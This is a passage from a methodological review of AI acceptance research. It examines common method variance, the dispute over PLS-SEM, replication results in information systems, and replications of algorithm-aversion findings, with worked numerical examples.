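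### How answering habits create correlations

Items with no shared meaning can also correlate because of how people answer. Some respondents agree with most statements, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some try to seem consistent. A simple model treats each standardised answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = trait loading × belief + method loading × answering habit + error

The trait loading is how strongly the answer depends on the belief that the item is meant to measure. The method loading is how strongly it depends on the habit. Suppose that two items measure different beliefs, that both have the same loadings, and that the habit has nothing to do with either belief. Then:

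observed correlation = (trait loading)² × true correlation + (method loading)²

With a trait loading of 0.8 and a method loading of 0.4, the belief accounts for 64% of the variance in each answer, the habit for 16%, and error for the remaining 20%. If the true correlation between the beliefs is zero, the observed correlation is 0.64 × 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, which would be statistically significant in a survey of 300 people. If the true correlation is 0.30, the observed correlation is 0.64 × 0.30 + 0.16, or about 0.35.

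The observed correlation can also be lower than the true one. With these loadings, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.54, because measurement error weakens it by more than the habit strengthens it. The two effects cancel out at a true correlation of about 0.44. Common method variance is therefore most misleading where the true relationship is weak or absent.

Researchers average several items partly to reduce error, but averaging does not remove a habit that affects every item. If each belief in this example had four items, the false correlation between the two averages would be 0.19 instead of 0.16.

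Siemsen, Roth and Oliveira show in *Common Method Bias in Regression Models With Linear, Quadratic, and Interaction Effects* that common method variance can raise or lower a correlation between two measures, depending on how evenly it affects them. If the habit affects only one of the two items in the example, the second term of the formula disappears, and a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.19. They also show that the bias generally falls as researchers add predictors that are affected by the same variance. The bias in one path of a model with seven constructs may therefore be smaller than the simple formula suggests.

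### How large is the effect in TAM studies?

The formula does not help much unless someone knows the method loading. Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, looked for the effect by comparing 75 data sets on the link between perceived usefulness and use of a technology. All of these measured usefulness with agree–disagree scales or similar ones, but they measured use in different ways.

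| How researchers measured use | Example | Average correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Computer records | Logged time on the system | 0.16 |
| A number from the respondent | Hours of use last week | 0.29 |
| A frequency scale | "Not at all" to "very often" | 0.42 |
| An agree–disagree scale | "I use the system regularly" | 0.59 |

The correlation was higher when the question about use more closely resembled the questions about usefulness. This difference in method accounted for 56% of the variance between studies. Usefulness explains less than 3% of the variance in use at the top of the table and 35% at the bottom.

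Sharma and colleagues also estimated the correlation with no common method variance at all, and got 0.01 after controlling for differences such as whether the respondents were students. This estimate is much less reliable than the averages, because it depends on turning a ranking of methods into numbers and extending a line beyond the data. Without the controls, it is between 0.15 and 0.20. Nobody assigned methods to studies at random, so the studies with computer records may have differed in other ways, and logs may measure a different aspect of use from respondents' statements about how regularly they use a system. But the order of the four averages is hard to explain if the questionnaire makes no difference, and it held when Sharma and colleagues left out the studies with computer records.

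Surveys about AI mostly measure intention, which Sharma and colleagues did not study. Researchers usually measure it with agree–disagree items in the same questionnaire as usefulness, as Musyaffi and colleagues did with their accounting students. The last row of the table covers this combination, so there is good reason to suspect that the correlations are inflated, though the amount could be different for intention.

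Malhotra, Kim and Patil (2006) found a much smaller effect. In *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, they reanalysed 216 correlations from information systems research and estimated that common method variance inflates a correlation by about 0.10 or less. Most of the significant correlations remained significant after correction. They used a marker variable, one of the standard remedies, so confidence in their result depends on whether that remedy works.

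### Do the usual remedies work?

A marker variable is a question that should have nothing to do with the topic, such as one about a favourite colour in a survey on AI. If it correlates with the other answers anyway, researchers attribute the correlation to the method and remove it:

corrected correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) / (1 − marker correlation)

In the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, a marker with the same method loading of 0.4 would correlate 0.16 with the other items, and correcting for it would reduce a false correlation of 0.16 to zero. But a question about colour is concrete and harmless, so people's answering habits may affect it less than they affect opinion questions. If the marker's method loading were only 0.2, it would correlate 0.08 with the other items, and a false correlation of about 0.09 would remain after the correction. That is still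 statistically significant in a survey of 1,000 people. A marker is worth including, but a small correction can mean either that there is little bias or that the marker didn't pick it up. Malhotra and colleagues' estimate of 0.10 is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum.

Harman's single-factor test is weaker. Researchers put every item into one factor analysis, which identifies common patterns in the answers, and usually declare the data safe if the first factor explains less than half of the variance. If a questionnaire had seven constructs with four items each, the same loadings as before, and no true correlations between constructs, every observed correlation between them would be an artefact. Yet the first factor would explain only about 26% of the variance, so the questionnaire would pass easily. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the correlations are sound. Sharma and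 colleagues also note that researchers have not established the validity of either Harman's test or the marker technique.

Separating the measures in time works better because it changes how researchers collect the data instead of trying to repair it afterwards. Asking about usefulness today and intention in three weeks removes the effect of a passing mood and makes it harder for respondents to match their earlier answers. But a person who always ticks "agree" will do so again in three weeks, and questions with similar meanings will still be similar. Some people will also have changed their minds, which lowers the correlation for a legitimate reason. Only three of Sharma and colleagues' 75 data sets separated the measures in time, too few to estimate how much it helps.

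Sharma and colleagues recommend changing the type of question, for example by asking how many hours people use AI instead of whether they agree with a statement. This is easy to do and addresses the problem directly. It does not work for beliefs, because there is no natural unit for how useful someone thinks AI is, but only one of the two measures has to change.

### What an item-wording baseline would add

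None of these remedies deals with semantic overlap. To address it, researchers could estimate the correlations that the wording implies before they collect data, and publish them next to the results. Some tools for this already exist. *SEMbeddings* (2025) describes a method for checking from the text of the items whether a questionnaire is likely to fit its intended structure. In a study of technology acceptance, *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses* (2025) used artificial answers generated from the meaning of the items. These had the same factor structure as human answers and helped identify relationships that similar wording might have inflated.

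A baseline would be most useful for showing which findings tell us something new. Suppose the wording implies a correlation of 0.5 between usefulness and intention. A survey that finds 0.5 has added little, but if it finds 0.1, something is stopping people who think AI is useful from wanting to use it, and that is worth investigating. Researchers can easily overlook such a result at present because they compare every correlation with zero.

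Subtracting the baseline from the observed correlation would not give the true effect, partly because the predictions are too rough. Hommel and Arslan estimate that when their model predicts a positive correlation between scales, the prediction is about as precise as a correlation from a pilot study of 20 people. The model has also learned from ordinary questionnaires, so its predictions probably include real links between attitudes as well as the usual amount of common method variance. Subtracting them would remove some of what the researchers want to measure.

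Comparing groups that answered the same questionnaire avoids part of this difficulty. If perceived usefulness strongly predicts intention to use AI among nurses but hardly at all among teachers, the wording cannot be the whole explanation. The groups might still differ in how they tend to answer questionnaires, so the comparison is more convincing if the researchers also ask people, some weeks later, how many times they used AI in the past seven days.

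## Does the usual statistical method give misleading support to the models?

Many studies of AI acceptance, including Musyaffi and colleagues' study of accounting students, estimate their path coefficients with PLS-SEM, which scores each construct as a weighted sum of its items. No estimation method can remove common method variance by itself, so problems in the questionnaire carry over into the results. Critics of PLS-SEM argue that it also adds its own errors and seldom detects when a model is wrong.

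### From answers to path coefficients

Suppose a questionnaire has three items on usefulness and three on intention, and the model has one path between the two constructs. The software standardises the answers and adds up each person's three answers on each construct to get a score called a composite. It then gives each usefulness item a weight proportional to its correlation with the intention composite, and each intention item a weight proportional to its correlation with the usefulness composite. It recalculates the composites with these weights and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. In a larger model, an item's weight depends on all the constructs that the model connects to the item's own construct.

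The software then runs ordinary regressions on the composites, using equations like those of TAM. It uses bootstrapping to estimate how precise the coefficients are. From a sample of 147 students, it draws 147 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and reruns the whole analysis. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the coefficients shows how much they might vary by chance.

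Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Marketing or methodology?* that PLS-SEM differs from regression on simple sums only in how it weights the items. They compared the two methods in three public data sets, including a TAM survey. In the TAM survey and one other data set, every PLS composite correlated at 0.99 or more with the plain sum of the same items. The only exception in the third, on customer satisfaction, was loyalty, where the correlation was 0.93 because one item had little in common with the other two.

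Defenders of PLS-SEM have published similar results. *Going beyond the untold facts in PLS–SEM and moving forward* (Hair, Sarstedt and colleagues, 2024) estimated the customer satisfaction model with PLS weights and with equal weights. With the bad item removed, none of the 12 paths differed by more than 0.025. When the item was included, the path from satisfaction to loyalty was 0.485 with PLS weights and 0.406 with equal weights. Hair and colleagues count this as an advantage, since PLS-SEM gave the bad item little weight. But researchers would normally drop such an item anyway, so the usual benefit of the weights is small.

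### Measurement error and attenuation

Factor-based structural equation modelling treats each answer as the effect of an unobserved factor, such as a belief that AI is useful, plus error. It estimates the error separately and calculates the links between the factors themselves. A composite mixes the belief and the error together, which weakens its correlations with other composites. This is called attenuation:

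observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Reliability is the share of a scale's variance that is not error. If two beliefs correlate at 0.50 and both scales have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.40. One belief would then appear to explain 16% of the variance in the other instead of 25%.

With two or more predictors, attenuation can also change which one looks more important. Suppose usefulness and ease of use have the same true effect on intention and correlate at 0.6, and the intention scale has a reliability of 0.8.

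| | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on intention | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Reliability of the scale | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Coefficient from the regression | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Both scales pass the usual reliability threshold of 0.7, yet usefulness appears to matter much more. The gap is about as large as the one between the average paths in *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education*. This does not show that unreliable scales caused the paper's gap, but readers should compare the reliabilities before concluding that usefulness matters more. Plain regression on averaged items has the same problem, so dropping PLS-SEM would not solve it.

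### Rejecting a wrong model

A factor-based model also predicts the correlation between every pair of items. If two factors correlate at 0.5 and all the items have loadings of 0.8, an item from one factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 with an item from the other. A chi-square test compares all the predicted correlations with the observed ones, and researchers reject the model if the differences are larger than chance would explain. PLS-SEM in its usual form has no established equivalent of this test.

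Rönkkö, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Least Squares Path Modeling*, give an example of an error that can go unnoticed with PLS-SEM. Peng and Lai (2012) used the method to study manufacturers and concluded that trust in suppliers affects customer satisfaction only by improving operational performance. If that were true, the correlation between trust and satisfaction would equal the correlation between trust and performance multiplied by the correlation between performance and satisfaction. Rönkkö and colleagues fitted the same model with factor-based methods and got a chi-square of 174, when a correct model would give about 74. Adding a direct path from trust to satisfaction, estimated at 0.48, reduced the chi-square to 118, so the original conclusion was almost certainly wrong. The improved model still failed the chi-square test.

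The paths in basic TAM cannot fail in this way because they always fit the model's correlations exactly, but those in larger models can. Musyaffi and colleagues' model has seven constructs and 13 paths, which leaves eight pairs of constructs without a direct path. Each missing path is a claim that the data could contradict, unless the model lets the two constructs correlate freely.

### Chance correlations and mislabelled constructs

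The PLS weights depend on correlations in the sample, so items that happen to correlate with another construct get more weight. The composites then correlate more strongly than they should. In simulations with 100 respondents and a true correlation near zero, Rönkkö and colleagues found that the PLS estimates formed two clusters, one on each side of zero.

In their 2023 article, they added a meaningless construct to the customer satisfaction data, measured by three items made from simulated dice rolls. One version of the model connected satisfaction and loyalty to the dice but not to each other, and the software weighted the items to suit the dice. The correlation between satisfaction and loyalty fell to 0.02, compared with 0.58 when the items were simply added up.

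Hair and colleagues reply that researchers do not build such models. They also found that none of the paths to the dice were statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise 10,000 times, tests of these paths gave false positives about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. This is good evidence against the claim that PLS-SEM routinely finds effects in noise. The remaining risk is mostly in small samples, for constructs that hardly correlate with the rest of the model. Among Musyaffi and colleagues' students, usefulness and ease of use both correlated strongly with intention, so chance could distort their weights only slightly. It could distort the weights more for an added scale that was weakly related to the other constructs, such as one measuring privacy concerns.

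The weights also depend on the rest of the model. Rönkkö and colleagues analysed the manufacturing data with several arrangements of the same constructs. One version of the composite for trust in suppliers correlated at only 0.24 to 0.43 with the other versions, although all used the same items and respondents. So two AI studies with identical questions about trust may not have measured quite the same thing if their models differ.

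The critics' other main objection is to the checks researchers use to show that their constructs are sound and distinct. Two common statistics are composite reliability, which is similar to Cronbach's alpha, and average variance extracted, the average share of an item's variance that its construct explains. A traditional rule is that a construct should explain more of the variance in its own items than it shares with any other construct. Rönkkö and colleagues took a survey about companies' reputations and deliberately assigned items to the wrong constructs. The model still passed the checks, and it also passed when they merged the items on a company's likeability with those on its competence. In ten random assignments, the rule for distinctness detected the problem in only five.

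Hair and colleagues say these checks are out of date. They tried all 8,400 ways of assigning the items and found that a newer measure, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), flagged 99.0% of these assignments. HTMT divides the average correlation between two constructs' items by the average correlation within each construct, and it should stay below 0.85 or 0.9. Musyaffi and colleagues used HTMT, the better check.

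But most random assignments are easy to catch, because they put unrelated items together. The merged model is harder to catch and matters more for acceptance research, where the usual worry is that two constructs are nearly the same. Hair and colleagues concede that the usual reliability and validity statistics do not detect it. They used a separate test of whether the items measure one thing, and acknowledge that guidelines for PLS-SEM, including their own, do not emphasise such tests.

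In *Notes from the Editors*, Guide and Ketokivi (2015) warned contributors to the *Journal of Operations Management* that papers using PLS would probably be rejected without peer review. Rönkkö and colleagues report that the two editors wanted authors to justify the method themselves instead of citing others who recommend it. Researchers studying AI still use PLS, and all 119 studies in *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* did so. The method is easy to use and rarely rejects a model, which helps researchers publish in journals that favour supported hypotheses.

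### The case for composites

The best argument for PLS-SEM is that a composite can be a legitimate measure in its own right. Factor-based models assume that a hidden attitude causes all the answers. Guenther, Guenther and colleagues, in *PLS-SEM and reflective constructs* (2025), argue that people often form an attitude on the spot, from whatever comes to mind, so the items may have no fixed attitude to reflect. The paper treats both factors and composites as proxies for an idea that nobody can observe directly.

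The choice between the two can change a result. Henseler, Schuberth and colleagues (2025), in *Why researchers should be cautious about using PLS-SEM*, describe two composites, each with three items that correlate at 0.5 with one another. The composites correlate at 0.70, but HTMT is 0.93. HTMT is higher because it corrects for unreliability. Three such items have an alpha of 0.75, and 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93. The two constructs are almost the same if disagreement among the items is error, but clearly distinct if each item adds something of its own, and the data alone are not enough to tell which is right.

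This also affects how to read simulations. Guenther and colleagues conclude that PLS-SEM is safer when nobody knows which model is true, citing a study in which factor-based methods applied to composite data had up to 11 times as much bias as PLS-SEM applied to factor data. But in a simulation built on composites, the right answer in the example above is 0.70 by definition, so a method that corrects for error will look badly biased.

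For TAM, the factor interpretation seems more natural. Davis chose items that are near-synonyms, so when someone answers them differently, the most likely reason is a slip or a misreading. Researchers who report Cronbach's alpha already assume something similar. A composite makes more sense for a construct like UTAUT's facilitating conditions, where training and technical help are separate and add up. Even there, Rönkkö, Lee and colleagues (*Rejoinder*, 2023) argue that researchers should compare PLS weights with simpler ones, such as equal weights, and explain why they prefer the PLS weights.

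Another defence of PLS-SEM is that it is meant for prediction. Researchers can estimate a model on some respondents and test how well it predicts the answers of others, which is a useful check on any model. But most acceptance studies state hypotheses about what influences what and count how many their data support. A predictive aim does not justify conclusions about influence, and the models usually predict another answer on the same questionnaire.

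A third option is consistent PLS, which corrects the method. It estimates the reliability of each composite, divides each correlation between composites by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, and then runs the regressions. In the earlier example, this turns 0.40 back into 0.50. If the factor model is right, the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. In small samples, though, the correction also magnifies any correlation that is too high by chance. Rönkkö and colleagues cite simulations in which the corrected estimates had twice the variance of those from a standard factor-based method.

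### The exchange of 2025 and after

The latest round of the dispute began with *Improving PLS-SEM use for business marketing research* (2023), in which Guenther and colleagues found that researchers were increasingly using the method, often for reasons that were "not fully convincing". They recommended following the existing guidelines more closely. Henseler and colleagues replied that the guidelines were the problem. Henseler had earlier defended PLS, in 2014, and helped develop both HTMT and consistent PLS.

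Their main example is an invented study of 100 buyers. Trust in the seller raises the intention to buy again (true coefficient 0.81), and a marketing tactic raises it slightly (0.15). Sellers mostly use the tactic on buyers who trust them little. The questionnaire measures trust with two items, which have a composite reliability of 0.72. PLS-SEM overstated this reliability at 0.87 and underestimated the effect of trust by 38%. It also made the tactic appear to lower the intention to buy again, because the error-prone trust score did not fully capture how little the targeted buyers trusted the seller. Consistent PLS recovered the true pattern.

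A plain regression on the average of the two items, calculated from their true values, produces the same mistake that Henseler and colleagues attribute to PLS-SEM alone. It gives about 0.50 for trust and −0.15 for the tactic. The example is a good argument for correcting measurement error, but it gives little reason to replace PLS weights with simple averages.

Guenther and colleagues call the bias trivial in practice. They cite evidence that PLS-SEM overstates loadings, the correlations between items and their construct, by about 0.05 on average. After a correction of that size, 87% of 1,825 published values of average variance extracted would still pass. But they also cite evidence that the error is about 0.1 or more for constructs with three items, which are common in acceptance surveys. Correcting for that would raise the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.65, and fewer values would pass.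 They propose using several methods on the same data and checking whether the conclusions agree.

Cheah, Sarstedt and colleagues, who are proponents of PLS-SEM, published the tutorial *Consistent Partial Least Squares Structural Equation Modeling Using SmartPLS* in March 2026. It presents consistent PLS, the corrected version of the method, as appropriate when researchers think of their constructs as factors, but describes its use as still "nascent". According to the tutorial, the standard tests of prediction do not readily apply to the corrected version, so researchers cannot easily use both the correction and those tests to defend their use of PLS-SEM.

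The tutorial analyses synthetic answers for 400 employees with five methods, including factor-based modelling and regression on averages, and the main conclusions agree across them. This was a fairly easy test, because the data were designed to suit a factor model. However, two of the three main fit measures reported for consistent PLS supported the model and one rejected it, and Cheah and colleagues judged the fit satisfactory overall. Christian Ringle, a co-author of both the tutorial and the 2025 reply, discloses a financial interest in SmartPLS, the software that the tutorial uses.

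### Which published results are exposed

Small differences between path coefficients are the least reliable results. Musyaffi and colleagues' coefficients for usefulness and ease of use differ by only about one standard error, judging by the p-values, which is weak evidence that usefulness matters more. A scale for ease of use that was slightly less reliable than the one for usefulness could also produce a gap of that size.

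Average variance extracted and composite reliability alone are weak evidence that two constructs are distinct. HTMT is better, but researchers should report its confidence interval. Musyaffi and colleagues' highest HTMT value, between satisfaction and intention, is below the limit of 0.9, but with only 147 students the upper end of its interval could well reach 0.9. If satisfaction and intention are nearly the same thing, satisfaction will be the strongest predictor of intention whatever the students think of AI.

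Claims that a whole model "fits" deserve little weight unless the model has passed a test it could have failed. Explaining a high share of the variance is not such a test. Peng and Lai's model shows that a plausible set of significant paths can leave out an important one.

Plain regression would almost certainly still show a positive link between usefulness and intention, because the weighted scores that PLS builds from strongly correlated items are nearly identical to simple sums. Correcting for measurement error would usually make the correlation larger. As Hair and colleagues point out, other researchers have also replicated TAM and UTAUT with different techniques.

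Readers can check much of this themselves when a study publishes the correlations between its constructs and the reliability of each scale. Those figures are enough to run the regression, correct it for unreliability and see whether the ranking of the predictors changes.

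## Do the findings hold up when studies are repeated?

Recalculating a published model can reveal mistakes in the analysis, but it reuses the same people's answers. To find out whether a result was a fluke of one sample, researchers have to collect new data. *A Replication Manifesto* (Dennis and Valacich, 2014) distinguishes three ways of doing this.

An exact replication copies both the method and the context, so if the original study surveyed American business undergraduates, the replication does too. A methodological replication keeps the questions, treatments and statistics but changes the context, for example by surveying professionals in Brazil. A conceptual replication tests the same hypotheses with different measures, treatments or analyses, for example by rewording the survey questions.

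Dennis and Valacich consider conceptual replication the strongest form, because a result that survives new wording cannot depend on the old wording. This is a good argument when the replication succeeds, but a failure is harder to interpret because supporters of the theory can blame the new questions. They have fewer excuses when an exact replication fails.

### The Information Systems Replication Project

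The largest organised attempt to repeat studies in information systems, the discipline that produced TAM, began in October 2018. It was run by *MIS Quarterly*, which published Davis's 1989 article, and *AIS Transactions on Replication Research*, which specialises in replications that highly ranked journals seldom print. The two journals aimed to repeat studies from 25 articles in top journals and invited any researcher to propose a replication. They received 31 proposals, which led to 21 papers.

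*Replication Crisis or Replication Reassurance* (Dennis, Brown and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results of 21 replications. Sixteen of the original studies were surveys, four were experiments, and one used data collected from the web. Only two replications were exact, while eight were methodological and 11 conceptual. Most of the studies concerned neighbouring topics, such as online privacy and security policies at work, but they typically used questionnaire surveys, as acceptance researchers also do.

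To compare each replication with its original, Dennis and colleagues counted which hypotheses the data supported and calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + lost + gained)

Here "both" is the number of hypotheses supported in both studies, "lost" the number supported only in the original, and "gained" the number supported only in the replication. A score of 1 means the two studies supported exactly the same hypotheses, and 0 means they supported none in common. For example, a replication in China of a study of online shopping had eight in both, five lost and two gained, so its F1 was 16/23, or 0.70. Seven more hypotheses were supported in neither study, and F1 does not count them.

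The average F1 was 0.709 across the 20 replications with counts. Dennis and colleagues call this good, given that the typical replication differed from its original in at least two important ways. They also found that replications close to the original did no better than those that changed a lot. They conclude that good theories in the field are likely to hold across times, technologies, users and places, and that the discipline has "replication reassurance" instead of a replication crisis.

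### Checking the verdict against the counts

Dennis and colleagues did not publish totals for the counts in their table, so the totals below are a new tally.

| Type of replication | Studies with counts | Hypotheses supported originally | Supported again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| Methodological | 8 | 63 | 39 | 62% |
| Conceptual | 10 | 66 | 47 | 71% |
| All | 20 | 146 | 97 | 66% |

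About a third (34%) of the originally supported hypotheses were not supported when the studies were repeated. Dennis and colleagues write that about a third or more of the research in leading psychology and science journals is not reproducible, and that this has led people to speak of a crisis. By this measure, information systems is at the lower end of that range.

The comparison is rough because replication projects in psychology usually test one main result per study, whereas this tally includes every hypothesis. In some fields, far more than a third of findings fail to replicate. Replication Index's *Which Social Psychology Results Were Successfully Replicated in the OSF-Reproducibility Project?* reports that only 36% of 100 studies from top journals in social and cognitive psychology replicated. Information systems looks better than that, but 36% is a low standard.

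The average F1 also needs a baseline. Across the 20 pairs of studies, the data supported 73% of the hypotheses in the originals and 57% in the replications. At those rates, the pooled F1 would be about 0.64 even if the two sets of results were unrelated, compared with the actual 0.75. The original results were still informative about the replications, because hypotheses supported in the originals were supported again 66% of the time, while those not supported in the originals were supported in the replications 31% of the time (17 of 54).

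Six of the 17 hypotheses supported in the original studies failed in the two exact replications, even though the country, type of participant and technology were the same. A change of context cannot easily explain those failures, but chance could, in either the originals or the replications. Dennis and colleagues take the lack of a pattern across contexts as a sign that theories hold in different settings, but we would also expect no pattern if many failures had little to do with context. With only 20 studies, a real pattern would also be easy to miss.

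When studies were repeated, 79 of 113 supported hypotheses (70%) were supported again in the surveys, compared with 15 of 29 (52%) in the four experiments. The gap could be due to chance, and a single experiment accounts for six of the 14 experimental hypotheses that were not supported again. But surveys would be expected to do better if questionnaires tend to reproduce their own correlations.

The 21 studies were not a random sample either, because volunteers chose what to repeat. In *Information Systems Replication Project*, Dennis (2018) invited them to take part and wrote that his journal's experience had been the opposite of a replication crisis. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume "all studies are valid when published", so they treat a failed replication as information about where a theory applies and rule out the possibility that the original result was wrong.

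### From personal computers to virtual reality

The replication closest to research on AI acceptance is *American and Chinese Students and Acceptance of Virtual Reality* (George, Chi and Zhou, 2020), which repeated a well-known study of the technology acceptance model (TAM) and national culture. It kept the original scales but surveyed students at one American and one Chinese university about virtual reality instead of personal computers and handheld digital assistants. It found no support for any of the hypotheses that the original study had supported (an F1 score of 0).

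Srite and Karahanna (2006), in *The Role of Espoused National Cultural Values in Technology Acceptance*, tested whether a person's cultural values make TAM's main links stronger or weaker. For example, they expected the opinions of family, friends and professors to matter more to people who dislike uncertainty. Their hypotheses were not about the main links themselves, so the results don't show that TAM fails with new technology.

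Their article contained two studies that already disagreed with each other. One surveyed 181 students about personal computers, and the other surveyed 116 MBA students about handheld devices. Only one of the six hypotheses, about uncertainty, was supported in both. The estimated effect of masculine values on the link between ease of use and intention, for example, was −0.49 among the computer users (not significant) and 0.52 among the MBA students (significant at the 10% level). Estimates that differ this much suggest that the samples were too small to measure such effects, so it is not surprising that a third sample gave different results.

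The main links in the technology acceptance model (TAM) were more consistent between the two studies. The path coefficient from usefulness to intention was 0.29 in one study and 0.34 in the other, and the coefficient from ease of use to usefulness was 0.40 and 0.46. An F1 of 0 does not show that these links disappeared with virtual reality.

The problem is more likely that the cultural effects were never well established than that virtual reality is too different from the earlier devices, as Dennis and colleagues suggest it may be. Six of the replications used a different technology from the original, and four of those scored above the average. One moved from websites to mobile banking and again found support for all ten hypotheses.

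### When recurrence is weak evidence

A successful replication makes it unlikely that the original result came from chance, a coding mistake or an odd group of respondents. It does not rule out causes that both studies share. If researchers reuse Davis's items on the same agree–disagree scale in a single sitting, the same overlap in meaning between items and the same answering habits can affect the new results.

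In the earlier example, two beliefs are unrelated, but an answering habit produces a correlation of 0.19 between two four-item scales. That correlation would be statistically significant in about nine in ten surveys of 300 people. If the beliefs really did correlate at 0.30, practically every such survey would show a significant link. A successful replication is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the link is real as if it is an artefact, and even ten successes in a row would be less than three times as likely.

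The size of the correlation is more informative than its significance. In this example, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.41, which researchers can usually distinguish from 0.19 with a survey of 300 people. But they rarely know how strong the answering habit is, so they rarely know which figure to expect.

This applies most to the link between ease of use and usefulness, which Gefen and Larsen reproduced from newspaper articles without surveying anyone. Another survey that finds this link adds very little. The same point also explains why the hundreds of AI surveys agree so well on the sign of TAM's links but vary so much on their strength.

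### What a severe replication would change

In a severe replication, a result that was produced by the questionnaire would probably not hold up. Replacing words with synonyms would not make a replication severe, because the new items would overlap as much as the old ones. Researchers could instead ask about particular tasks, as Humlum and Vestergaard did. They could also randomly give half of the respondents the original items and the other half the new ones. The two groups would otherwise be alike on average, so if the correlation were much lower with the new items, the wording would be responsible for the difference.

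Changing the outcome measure is a harder test. Judging by Sharma and colleagues' comparison, many links would probably shrink considerably if researchers replaced "I intend to use AI" with a record of actual use.

Repeating a study with a different population can show where its result applies. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Upper Secondary Mathematics Education* (2025) found that usefulness was the strongest predictor of Finnish students' intention to use generative AI in mathematics. Intrinsic motivation, meaning interest or enjoyment, had played a larger role in an earlier study in Hong Kong. The Finnish researchers attribute the difference to culture. But the Hong Kong students were at university and the Finnish students were at school, so age or the kind of coursework could also be the reason.

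The date of a study matters more for AI than for most technologies. *Student-AI Interaction* (2024), a study of 15 computing students, warns that its results may not replicate because both students' behaviour and the tools are changing quickly. If a 2023 survey about chatbots gives different results in 2026, the original may have been wrong, or it may have been right about the chatbots available at the time.

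When a replication changes several things at once, a different result is hard to explain. In the Information Systems Replication Project, a replication of an experiment on online privacy supported only two of the eight hypotheses that the original had supported, even with 1,319 participants. Dennis and colleagues point out that the European Union's data protection law came into force between the two studies. But the replication also used German students and their families and friends instead of paid online workers, so nobody can say how much the law mattered.

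### Direct replications of findings about AI

Few researchers have set out to repeat a particular finding about AI acceptance. The 2015 paper that made algorithm aversion a popular topic had 1,359 citations by February 2023, but *Selecting a study for replication*, a page about possibly repeating one of its experiments, mentions only one existing replication. There also appears to be no multi-site test, in which many laboratories follow the same protocol, of any major finding about AI acceptance.

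The clearest direct replication from 2024 to 2026 failed to reproduce the original finding. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported that reminding people of God made them more willing to rely on AI. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found an effect that was not statistically different from zero. In four of the experiments, the correlations between being reminded of God and relying on AI were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00.

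In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) argue that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on their existing attitudes to AI. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after the results were known, so it needs its own test on new participants. Moore and colleagues did not repeat three other experiments, and they could not determine why the effects failed to appear. The original paper also included data on how 53,563 people in 21 countries used automated financial advisers. Those data can show that religion and use are correlated, but they cannot replace the experiments as evidence of cause.

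Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran a more successful conceptual replication in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They tested a 2018 finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. They used a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. They registered their plan in advance, recruited participants through Prolific, and kept 280 after attention checks. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate predictions, so relying on the algorithm could affect their pay.

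Of the participants who had to choose between using the algorithm's forecasts unchanged and working alone, 51.1% chose the algorithm. Of those who could shift each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% did. The difference is 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 9 to 37), so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. Participants made a paid choice instead of rating their agreement with a statement, so similar wording or a habit of ticking "agree" could not have produced the difference.

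Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining how the algorithm works makes people more likely to use it. With the explanation, 63.9% chose the algorithm, compared with 60.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed, so their study cannot show that explanations make no difference.

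## Do publication incentives distort the literature?

Bohlen and colleagues reported their inconclusive result about explanations alongside a clear one about adjustable forecasts. A team with only the inconclusive result might not have written it up, and a journal might have rejected it. Publication incentives affect which studies of AI acceptance researchers run, what they report and what readers can find. Companies and campaign groups that pay for polls have incentives too.

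### Why there are so many acceptance surveys

An acceptance survey takes little preparation. Researchers can copy the items from Davis or from Venkatesh and colleagues and change the name of the technology. Their students will often answer for free, and paying 300 people £9 an hour to fill in a ten-minute questionnaire costs £450 plus the recruitment website's fee. Standard software then calculates the path coefficients and p-values in minutes. Researchers can repeat the study when a new AI product appears.

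*Artificial intelligence adoption in education* (Dahri and Al-Rahmi, 2026) reviewed 153 articles from 2021 to 2025. Two appeared in 2021, two in 2022, 16 in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 96 in 2025. Of the 153, 73 used a version of TAM and 53 a version of UTAUT, together 82%. That share is high partly because the search covered only articles that mention an acceptance model or a similar theory. Only five of the articles were experiments.

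*A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* (2025) did not require studies to use such a model. It covers 243 studies published since 2019, of which 150 used questionnaires. UTAUT was the most common theory, used in 50 studies. The number of articles grew fastest between 2022 and 2024.

Acceptance research was already growing before ChatGPT. In *Are Technology Acceptance Models still fit for purpose?*, O'Dea, Zhou and colleagues (2024) counted 10,743 journal articles from 2018 to 2023 with technology acceptance, TAM or UTAUT among their keywords, and the number rose every year. They take this as a sign that the field is thriving, but accept that popularity does not show that the models still work.

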